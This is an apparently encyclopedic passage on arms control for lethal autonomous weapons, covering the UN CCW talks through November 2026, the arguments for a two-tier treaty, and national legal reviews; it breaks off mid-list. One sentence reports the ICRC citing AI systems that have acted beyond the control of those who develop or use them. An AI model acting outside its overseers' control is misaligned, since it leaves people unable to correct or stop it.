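# Arms control for lethal autonomous weapons and its relation to general AI capabilities

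## What autonomous weapons are and what rules now cover them

A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. The United Nations usually calls these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners and newspapers prefer "killer robots". Arms control means limits, agreed between states, on developing, making, holding, transferring or using weapons. No treaty yet sets such limits specifically for autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict applies to them, and states have met in Geneva since 2014 to debate whether to add to it.

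General AI is relevant to arms control because the components that make a weapon autonomous (cameras, navigation, software that recognises objects) are largely the same as those in civil drones and robots. A government that wants to limit autonomous weapons therefore has to decide whether to restrict the weapons themselves or the underlying technology.

### One attack, step by step

Autonomous weapons are defined by the actions they can perform. Sari (2026), who examines what it means for a weapon to select a target, quotes one definition in which the system can "select and engage" targets without human intervention and a more recent one, from the UN talks, in which it can "identify, select, and engage" them.

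Suppose an army sends an armed drone over a road that enemy air-defence vehicles use. The first step is search, in which the drone's sensors sweep the road. Identification means recognising one of the shapes on the road as an air-defence vehicle rather than a lorry. If three such vehicles are in view, selection means choosing which of them to attack. Engagement is the attack itself.

Under remote control, a pilot does all of this by watching video. The aircraft may hold its own height and course, but it plays no part in the targeting. Under human approval, software does the searching, marks a shape as a probable air-defence vehicle and proposes it as a target, and nothing further happens until a person agrees. (Software that only proposes targets or actions to people is a decision-support system. On the usual definitions it is not an autonomous weapon, however quickly the people click.)

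Under human supervision, the software carries out every step of an attack unless somebody stops it. Human approval can look the same from outside, with one person at one screen, but a weapon that needs approval will not attack if that person does nothing. Under full autonomy, nobody is watching or nobody could intervene in time, so the commander exercises judgement only before launch, when choosing the area, hours and kind of target. The Turkish news service Anews points out that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely what, when or where it will strike.

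The definition in the UN talks covers both human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 wording is in a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which conducts the talks. The draft counts a system as a lethal autonomous weapon if its weapons and other parts can together identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand. It also counts if it is used only to damage objects, so the word "lethal" barely narrows the definition.

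Existing weapons fall at different points on this scale. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since about 1980, is the standard example of a supervised weapon. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires on incoming objects whose speed and course mark them as threats, unless the crew stops it. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from around 1990, operates with less human control. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles while it waits for a target and then flies into it. The Harpy waits for radar transmissions of a type stored in its memory and dives on their source without anyone confirming that particular target.

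Drones with terminal guidance are harder to classify. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, often after the radio link has failed. If a pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen and the software only holds the drone on course for it, a human has identified and selected the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. If the software can also look for a vehicle on its own once the link drops, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The chair of the talks drew a similar line on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he distinguished a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon sent against such a class counts as autonomous, which implies that one sent against the particular formation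 does not.

A weapon can select and engage targets without machine learning, in which software learns patterns from training data instead of following rules written by programmers. The Phalanx applies set criteria of speed and course, and the Harpy compares signals with a stored list. Both went into service long before the present wave of AI. Machine learning now lets weapons recognise things that nobody knows how to describe in rules, such as a person or a camouflaged vehicle in a camera image. It can also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. A rule written only for "AI weapons" would therefore not cover the Harpy, but extending it to everything that selects and engages targets would also cover the Phalanx, which hardly anyone proposes to ban.

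### Humanitarian law and the 1980 convention

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds all sides, whoever started the war. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when the facts change. These duties fall on states and people, not on machines, and they require judgements about circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in this body of law, gives the example of a civilian bus in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The bus becomes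 a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its route. A tank or a warship poses far less of a problem, because it is a military object by its nature. People are the hardest case, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes unlawful to attack at that moment.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly envision another such protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text that all the others want. This largely explains why the talks have lasted so long.

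### From 2013 to the summer of 2026

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that now has more than 300 member organisations, has demanded binding rules since 2013. The CCW's parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts at their 2016 review conference, and it first met in 2017. Its experts are largely diplomats, and any party may attend. The group agreed on non-binding guiding principles in 2019 and on further non-binding reports in 2022 and 2023.

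The talks sped up a little in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to agree on prohibitions by 2026, and the CCW's parties gave the group the more definite job of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let states that wanted a treaty work on the same document as states that did not. The group met for ten days in each of the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft, the rolling text, and revised it after each round. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating on the basis of that draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) records that 76 were ready by September 2026. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the convention and make up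 a majority of its members, but a majority has no special power under the consensus rule.

### The elements of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to stop the clock that evening, and the meeting ran into the early hours of Saturday. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, after a series of dated drafts (UNODA, 2026). The following week, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the convention's review conference. His speech names the groups of elements in the adopted text, according to an automatic transcript that the UN publishes without official status (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The drafts show what each group contained before adoption.

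Diplomats called the adopted text a "characterisation" and avoided the word "definition". It covers any system that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, whatever its makers designed it for. The chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on purpose. States may revise the characterisation later.

The December 2025 draft starts by stating that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. It then prohibits using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or that for some other reason cannot be used lawfully. It also prohibits use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. Under another clause, removed by 3 September, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that fail these tests. When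 in den Bosch introduced that day's draft, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He had therefore removed the clause and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the draft to address transfers.

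The adopted elements follow what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The prohibited tier contains only weapons that no army could lawfully use anyway. The ICRC made a similar complaint about the July draft, asking for additions so that the text would "not merely restate" existing law. It proposed one rule banning autonomous weapons that target people and another allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The second restriction had appeared in earlier drafts. Neither in den Bosch nor Human Rights Watch mentions either rule among the adopted elements.

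**Control and human judgement.** Here the delegations fought hardest, down to the order of the words. The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and sets out measures to secure it:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself, including through machine learning during the mission;
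- a means of deactivating the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because, as its delegate said in a United Nations transcript of the debate, the older phrase invited people to read it as continuous human control over the system. Singapore gave the example of air defence, saying that if threats arrive within seconds, a human has no time to intervene meaningfully. It added that a duty to keep control throughout would contradict the idea of autonomy. The ICRC largely agreed. In its view, the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can control the effects beforehand by restricting where, when and against what the weapon operates. But the ICRC disagreed with Canada and others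 about whether such restrictions are compulsory. The ICRC considered them already a minimum, while Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

The adopted text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but it does not settle how much control is required. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

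Under the December draft, states should reduce risk over a weapon's whole life cycle. They should review the legality of a new weapon and of any major modification, test the weapon in realistic simulations, train its operators, and reduce both bias in its data and automation bias, the tendency of people to go along with what a machine suggests. The July draft also required that the weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but some delegations did not recognise these as agreed terms in humanitarian law. The chair first tried to keep the terms by adding clarifications. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text omits them, along with all references to design and development. It still requires that people can understand the use of the weapon and its anticipated effects. The loss may not matter much for older systems like the Phalanx, but it matters more for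 weapons that rely on machine learning, because it is known to be difficult to explain why such software marked an object as a target.

**Responsibility.** Under the December draft states and individuals remain accountable for what they do with these weapons, since nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States are to provide controls that operators can understand, and to investigate incidents that may involve violations. The chair shortened this part in September and adjusted it to allow for the different treaty obligations of different states. (Türkiye, for example, is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that spells out many of the rules on attacks.)

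Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for diluting the text, and says they narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law and removed a reference to ethics. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch and Austria still judged the result good enough to negotiate from. The text is the first in which all the main military powers in the convention agree on what an autonomous weapon is and on some need for human control, but they disagree about its purpose. Türkiye stated as it joined the consensus that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Within days, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control.

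### The votes in New York and the November mandate

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. It cannot bind states, but its votes show their positions. On 6 November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a text that Austria had tabled. The text asked only that the CCW's parties work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation", a modest request that Stop Killer Robots laments in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

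On 29 October 2026 a resolution calling for negotiations on rules won 163 votes, again in the First Committee, whose texts then go to the full Assembly for adoption. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and nine abstentions, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Support had grown slightly even though the request had become stronger.

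The Assembly addresses related subjects in separate resolutions, and support for them varies widely. In 2025, it adopted a general resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). A resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and France and the United Kingdom voted against it.

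The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, and the parties disagreed over what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. In October the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and the campaigners wanted to finish within one year. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports, and the parties never carried out the formal review of the convention, which was the conference's official purpose.

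Delegations at the conference reached an agreement early on Saturday 21 November. The Group of Governmental Experts will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak, relying on Swiss radio, gives the replacement as "develop".

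The outcome is an advance on the group's previous mandate, because the parties have moved from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself and have fixed a date, but it fails to deliver what Guterres asked for. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (WAMC, 2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, who spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" and insisted that the way to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. By Stop Killer Robots' count, more than 95 states spoke for a treaty during the week, but the consensus rule will apply again in 2028. Armies have already begun to use weapons with at least some of these functions.

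### Four views on restraint

There are four main views on what to do. Most governments, along with the ICRC and the campaigners, want a binding treaty on the weapons themselves. The United States and Russia, among others, hold that existing humanitarian law suffices if states apply it properly through their own national rules; bdnews24 (2026) contrasts this position with the reply that the law leaves gaps in accountability. A third view is that the focus should be on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, with limits on how far anyone may develop it. The fourth is that universal rules are unlikely to achieve much, and that rival powers should seek narrow agreements on the few dangers they both fear. Much of the disagreement is about facts. A treaty on the weapons must distinguish them from ordinary automation, and limits on advanced AI help only if the weapons depend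 on it. Any agreement also depends on whether its parties could check on one another and whether it could withstand the military and economic pressure to build these weapons. Past cases in which states promised to give up useful weapons, and either kept or broke their word, offer some evidence.

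## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC says it aims to prevent the use of "the most unacceptable ones", and Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest. Supporters make four arguments for this position. Speeches tend to combine them, but they are better kept separate because they support different rules, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

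### Unpredictable effects

The ICRC calls autonomous weapons unpredictable. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains why by comparing them with a rifle, whose user knows roughly where the bullet will go. The user of an autonomous weapon sets a target description, an area and a time limit, but what the weapon strikes depends on what is in the area and how the software classifies it. Humanitarian law requires the people who plan an attack to anticipate and limit its effects. In a statement excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argues that a loss of human control would undermine their ability to do so.

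Opponents reply that autonomy can make attacks more precise. That could be true on average, but the duty concerns the particular attack that a commander is about to order. The argument from this duty supports limits on area, duration and type of target, plus a prohibition where the commander could not predict the attack well enough even with those limits. It does not support a general ban, because some autonomous weapons, such as one that searches an empty stretch of sea for warships for half an hour, are predictable enough for most purposes.

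According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), the ICRC added a newer reason to act quickly after the November conference, pointing to AI systems that have shown their potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. If the ICRC means general-purpose models, they are only loosely comparable to the recognition software in a drone, which does one narrow job and usually fails by mistaking one thing for another.

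### Human dignity

António Guterres objects to autonomous weapons even when they hit their intended targets. In a statement carried by the local station WZDM, he called machines that can take lives without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he and Spoljaric warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line", meaning the autonomous targeting of humans. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

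The argument is that killing a person is permissible, if ever, only when somebody has decided that this particular person may be killed. When an autonomous weapon kills a soldier because his outline matches a stored profile, nobody has made that decision about him. Using such a weapon would wrong the soldiers it killed even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier. Test results therefore cannot refute the argument, but it will not persuade people who do not share the intuition behind it.

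Critics can reply that an artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider individual soldiers either, and few people think that shells violate dignity in a way that rifle bullets do not. Supporters can answer that the crew at least decided to kill whoever was in that trench at that moment. Nobody makes such a decision when a weapon patrols a district for hours. This difference is real, but it gets smaller when the weapon patrols a smaller area for less time.

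The dignity argument applies only to weapons that attack people, so it does not support restricting one that attacks an unstaffed radar. It also has little influence in Geneva, where the delegations removed the reference to ethics in September. When the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, it relied mainly on legal and practical grounds.

### Gaps in accountability

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance. The commander launched it against air-defence vehicles, in an area where she had reason to expect no ambulances. The programmers trained the software years earlier, and the manufacturer's tests met the army's standard. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor generally has to prove a guilty state of mind, and nobody in this case had one. In a joint appeal published on the ICRC website in August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric foresee a world where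 accountability is "increasingly elusive" because responsibility for errors and breaches becomes harder to establish.

The accountability gap is only partial. The state that used the weapon is still responsible for the strike under international law, whatever its officers intended. But individuals escape criminal liability, and the evidence is often missing.

In its March 2026 statement *Box V*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft clause under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That clause does not help an investigator find out which person made a mistake. Traceability would do more for accountability, because it means that people can reconstruct afterwards what the weapon detected and why it attacked. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil and Cuba told the review conference's preparatory committee in September that they regretted the removal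 of traceability from the text. Mexico also wanted a stronger result on traceability.

### Cheap weapons and mass killing

AI scientists, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, have also argued for a treaty because autonomous weapons would let a few people carry out attacks that would otherwise require many. An attacker who wants to send a thousand remotely piloted drones against a thousand people at once needs about a thousand pilots. The attacker has to recruit and train them, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. If the drones can find and attack people without pilots, the number of people a small group can kill depends mainly on how many weapons it can obtain.

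Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, arguing that "individuals, nonstate actors, criminal groups" can already buy or make some autonomous weapons. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office similarly warned that weapons that target people will become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

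Massacres by autonomous swarms are still only a forecast, but there is some evidence of the harm cheap drones do to civilians. Mother Jones cites a UN report that attributes more than 80 percent of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure covers all kinds, so it shows little about the effects of autonomy.

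Criminals do not sign treaties, but a treaty could still help keep autonomous weapons from them, because armed groups often fight with weapons first made for armies. The ICRC notes from experience with other weapons that such groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous ones. If armies never order anti-personnel swarms, factories have less reason to mass-produce them and there are fewer to steal or resell. This reasoning fails to the extent that a group can get the same result from civil drones and freely available software.

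### The two-tier approach, clause by clause

Supporters prefer a two-tier treaty because a single ban on everything that selects and engages targets would exclude every country whose navy has a Phalanx gun. The table lists the clauses they want. Its right-hand column is based on the drafts and on what delegations told the preparatory committee in September.

| Clause | Effect | After the September 2026 session |
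|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | | |
| Weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering | Restates old law for new weapons | Brazil considers the language on prohibitions diluted |
| Use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Rules out attacks in which the commander is guessing | Brazil says the text falls short of recognising this prohibition |
| Weapons that target people | Adds a new prohibition | Absent, as it was from the July draft |
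| **Regulated** | | |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Keeps the software away from objects whose status can change | In the December 2025 draft, gone by July 2026 |
| Human control and judgement, with limits on targets, time and area | Ties each attack to a person's decision | Brazil finds a "baseline of measures"; Panama misses practical guidance |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Lets users foresee an attack and investigators reconstruct it | Removed |
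| Testing and legal review | Finds faults before use | France lists the review of modified weapons and the details of testing as unfinished |

Delegations disagree about how much of the two-tier approach survives in the adopted report. Spain told the committee that the report follows the approach, while Cuba listed it among the concerns missing from the text. Both have a point, since the report keeps the two tiers, but the tier of prohibited weapons adds almost nothing to existing law. That tier would change the law only if it included something like the rule on weapons that target people.

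### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC proposed exact wording for both missing clauses in August 2026. The first would prohibit states, "in all circumstances", from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine ban. It would also cover any other autonomous weapon whose target profile, the stored description that the weapon compares with its sensor data, represents people. Because the clause applies to weapons "designed or used" in these ways, it would bar an army from setting an anti-vehicle weapon to target infantry.

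The clause concerns what triggers the weapon and not who dies. An autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with its crew inside.

The ICRC gives three grounds for the ban:

- It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because soldiers surrender and fall wounded. The weapon might also break the rule against denying quarter, meaning against leaving no survivors.
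- Police forces might adopt the weapons. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which a target profile can hardly establish.
- The weapons would spread to criminals and armed groups.

The other addition reads "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". Under humanitarian law an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A mountain pass may qualify by its location, a hotel by its purpose if an army is about to turn it into a barracks, and a bus by its use if it is full of soldiers. A warship qualifies by its nature, so its status does not depend on circumstances like these, which can change within the hour.

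The ICRC's example of the civilian bus shows what can go wrong. Suppose forty soldiers board the bus at six in the morning. At half past six a commander launches an autonomous weapon with a profile of that bus and permission to search the road until nine. Her decision is lawful because the bus is a military objective at that moment. The soldiers get off at seven, and by eight the bus is back on its ordinary route, carrying commuters. At half past eight the weapon finds the bus, matches its shape and colour to the profile, and attacks what is now a civilian object. The software has not malfunctioned, but the weapon's sensors could never detect whether soldiers were aboard, which is what had made the bus a lawful target.

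A pilot watching by video might or might not have noticed the commuters. If the target had been a tank instead of a bus, it would still have been a military target at half past eight.

The restriction governs what an army may set the weapon to attack, so it does not help when the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. It also does not protect the children if the tank is parked beside a school, which is why supporters also want limits on area and duration. The rule would also make it harder to attack the ordinary vans and pickup trucks that many armies use to move troops and supplies, because a person would have to select each one as a target. An enemy could exploit that by using more of them.

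Both additions would leave many existing weapons unaffected. The Phalanx fires at missiles and the Harpy at military radars, and the ICRC considers both kinds of target military by nature. But a drone that finds and attacks infantry on its own would be illegal.

### How supporters read the November outcome

Campaigners regard the mandate of November 2026 as a defeat. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, told reporters that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". In the Los Angeles Times, Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which advocates international law, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at MIT and founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, conceded that "diplomats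 are very slow".

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months and rejected the American proposal to spend five years, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays The Guardian. The ICRC was more measured than the campaigners but drew a similar conclusion. It urged states to "find a way to deliver" on the 163 votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

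The forum's record gives them reason for pessimism. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol does exist, but it deals with clearing explosives after a war. In 2025 the convention's annual meeting shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions after the parties struggled to find a chair, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The full headline of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) includes the sentence "We must take the issue elsewhere."

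### Ways around the veto

One route starts with Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees (now 65 of the 128), he convenes a negotiating conference open to all states, including those outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends this route if consensus fails, and Panama raised it in the preparatory committee.

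Supporters may already have the majority that Article 8 requires. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, one more than needed, and by September the number had reached 70. But some of these parties may not be willing to negotiate over Russian and American objections, and a handful of absences would be enough to lose the majority. An Article 8 conference must also adopt a protocol in the same manner as states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so opponents could attend and insist on consensus again.

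A majority in the General Assembly can also open negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Support in the Assembly is broad but has barely changed in three years. According to the ICRC, 164 states backed an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 163 voted for negotiations in October 2026. The later resolution went further, so keeping nearly the same support was some achievement. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules, which is probably a better guide to how many might negotiate seriously.

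The willing states could also hold a conference of their own, as governments did for landmines and, in 2008, for cluster munitions. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International and now at Human Rights Watch, called for "an external process" of this kind, according to Amnesty International UK. The participants could set their own voting rules and admit any state that wished to join.

Some governments that want a treaty worry about moving the talks out of the CCW. South Africa asked the preparatory committee for a negotiating mandate, but in the same speech it cautioned against such a move because competing forums could deepen the divisions. India and South Korea also warned of fragmentation, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Stop Killer Robots considers starting negotiations more important than where they take place.

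### Would the treaty bind only those who would not build the weapons?

Singapore raised this objection with the preparatory committee in September. It said that it shares the aspiration to binding rules, but that a treaty without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". It added that a premature treaty is not the gold standard the world requires. Stated bluntly, the objection is that states with no prospect of building the weapons would renounce them, while the rest would continue to pursue them.

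Supporters of a treaty dispute the premise. Stop Killer Robots says the 46 states that were ready to negotiate in November 2025 included some that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Antena 3 reported that European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran expressed support or readiness for a new protocol at the 2026 conference. Ukraine's position is especially significant because it is at war and needs the technology more urgently than almost any other state. China's position is harder to believe because it had abstained in the General Assembly's First Committee a few weeks before the conference.

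The same article lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a binding law, though France had told the preparatory committee in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. With the United States, Russia and Israel also opposed, a treaty among willing states would probably begin without most of the leading developers, so the objection is largely right about membership.

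Supporters argue more convincingly that a treaty would do some good even without those states. Stop Killer Robots says that if not all states will take part, "those that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless", to protect its principles and the civilians who depend on them. The ICRC cites more practical benefits: clarity for developers, fewer costly redesigns, lower legal risks and shared standards across countries. Austria wants to avoid a "myriad of national approaches" to the same law. A treaty that also prohibited transfers would stop companies in member states from selling the banned weapons to anyone. Armies of non-member states might also have to change their methods when fighting alongside allies that had joined.

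Supporters' most ambitious hope is that a ban would stigmatize the weapons, so that even governments outside it would hesitate to use them openly. They cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. Stigma would probably work best against drones that hunt people, because the public can understand what is wrong with them without knowing humanitarian law. It would work less well against software that finds tanks, but the ICRC does not propose to ban that.

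## The case for relying on existing law and national rules

Opponents of a binding treaty want governments to apply existing humanitarian law through national rules and to choose their own forms of human control. Some add that a ban would deprive armies of weapons that may spare civilians. Russia, India and Türkiye are among the states that share the American position on existing law, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in September 2026. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

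### Where the opponents differ

Russia praises the weapons most strongly. Its delegate told the preparatory committee in September that the weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia was also the most stubborn on procedure. In November it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

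The United States has had more trouble accepting the word "control". According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, its delegation rejected "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith describes a commander's state of mind rather than her control over the weapon, so a commander who honestly trusted a faulty weapon might satisfy the American wording without having any means of stopping it. By September the United States had accepted "control and human judgment" and praised the paragraphs that explain the phrase. It now wants more work on how existing rules apply and suggests that states voluntarily share how they carry out their duties.

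Washington lobbied hard over the September text. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that it had formally approached at least six countries. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats, each with about ten legal experts, reworked the draft over about 15 hours. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The reported deletions included a rule that a human must review targets selected by AI before an attack.

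India's position is milder. It endorsed the September elements and asked for more time to deliberate, but it warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research. It also wants states to use the Geneva forum to compare how they apply the elements at home.

Türkiye is concerned about the text's legal effect. In a statement that the United Nations transcribed, it insisted that every "must" in the text only restates duties that a given state already has, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Israel has explained its position the least, apart from objecting to wording that might imply continuous control.

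China belongs to neither camp. In September it told the preparatory committee that it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, which goes further than Russia or Türkiye would. But it asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone, and it abstained in the October vote on negotiations. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that China had also declined to sign a voluntary declaration on military AI in February. China risks little by favouring rules in principle, because the consensus rule lets it block any it dislikes and its own definition of the weapons is narrow.

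### Legal reviews under Article 36

National control of new weapons usually starts with a review by lawyers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. They can reject the weapon or attach conditions, such as allowing the navy to use it only far from shipping lanes.

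The five opponents named above propose to rely on "existing law", but that law is not quite the same for each of them. Only Russia is a party to the protocol. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy. Türkiye said in September that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. It added that accepting the text did not mean accepting the text's rules as settled customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they had joined.

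Autonomous weapons also make the review harder. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can examine only the bullet and the barrel, because the soldier chooses the target. Software does part of the target selection in an autonomous weapon, so they also need to know how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank, and in what weather and surroundings. Tests measure this only for conditions like those of the test, and the results may no longer hold if engineers later retrain the software. States have not agreed how large a change requires a new review.

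A review also approves a weapon in general and cannot approve each attack. A weapon that searches for a particular bus might pass because the lawyers assumed that commanders would keep the search short. Whether a commander does so depends on her orders and training. Article 36 doesn't require states to disclose their reviews.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012 to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive regulates how the American military develops and uses such weapons, and it has never prohibited them. Under the 2023 version, a new autonomous weapon goes through these steps:

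1. The military service that wants the weapon works out whether it needs senior approval. A working group advises on this, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal offices and the Joint Staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).
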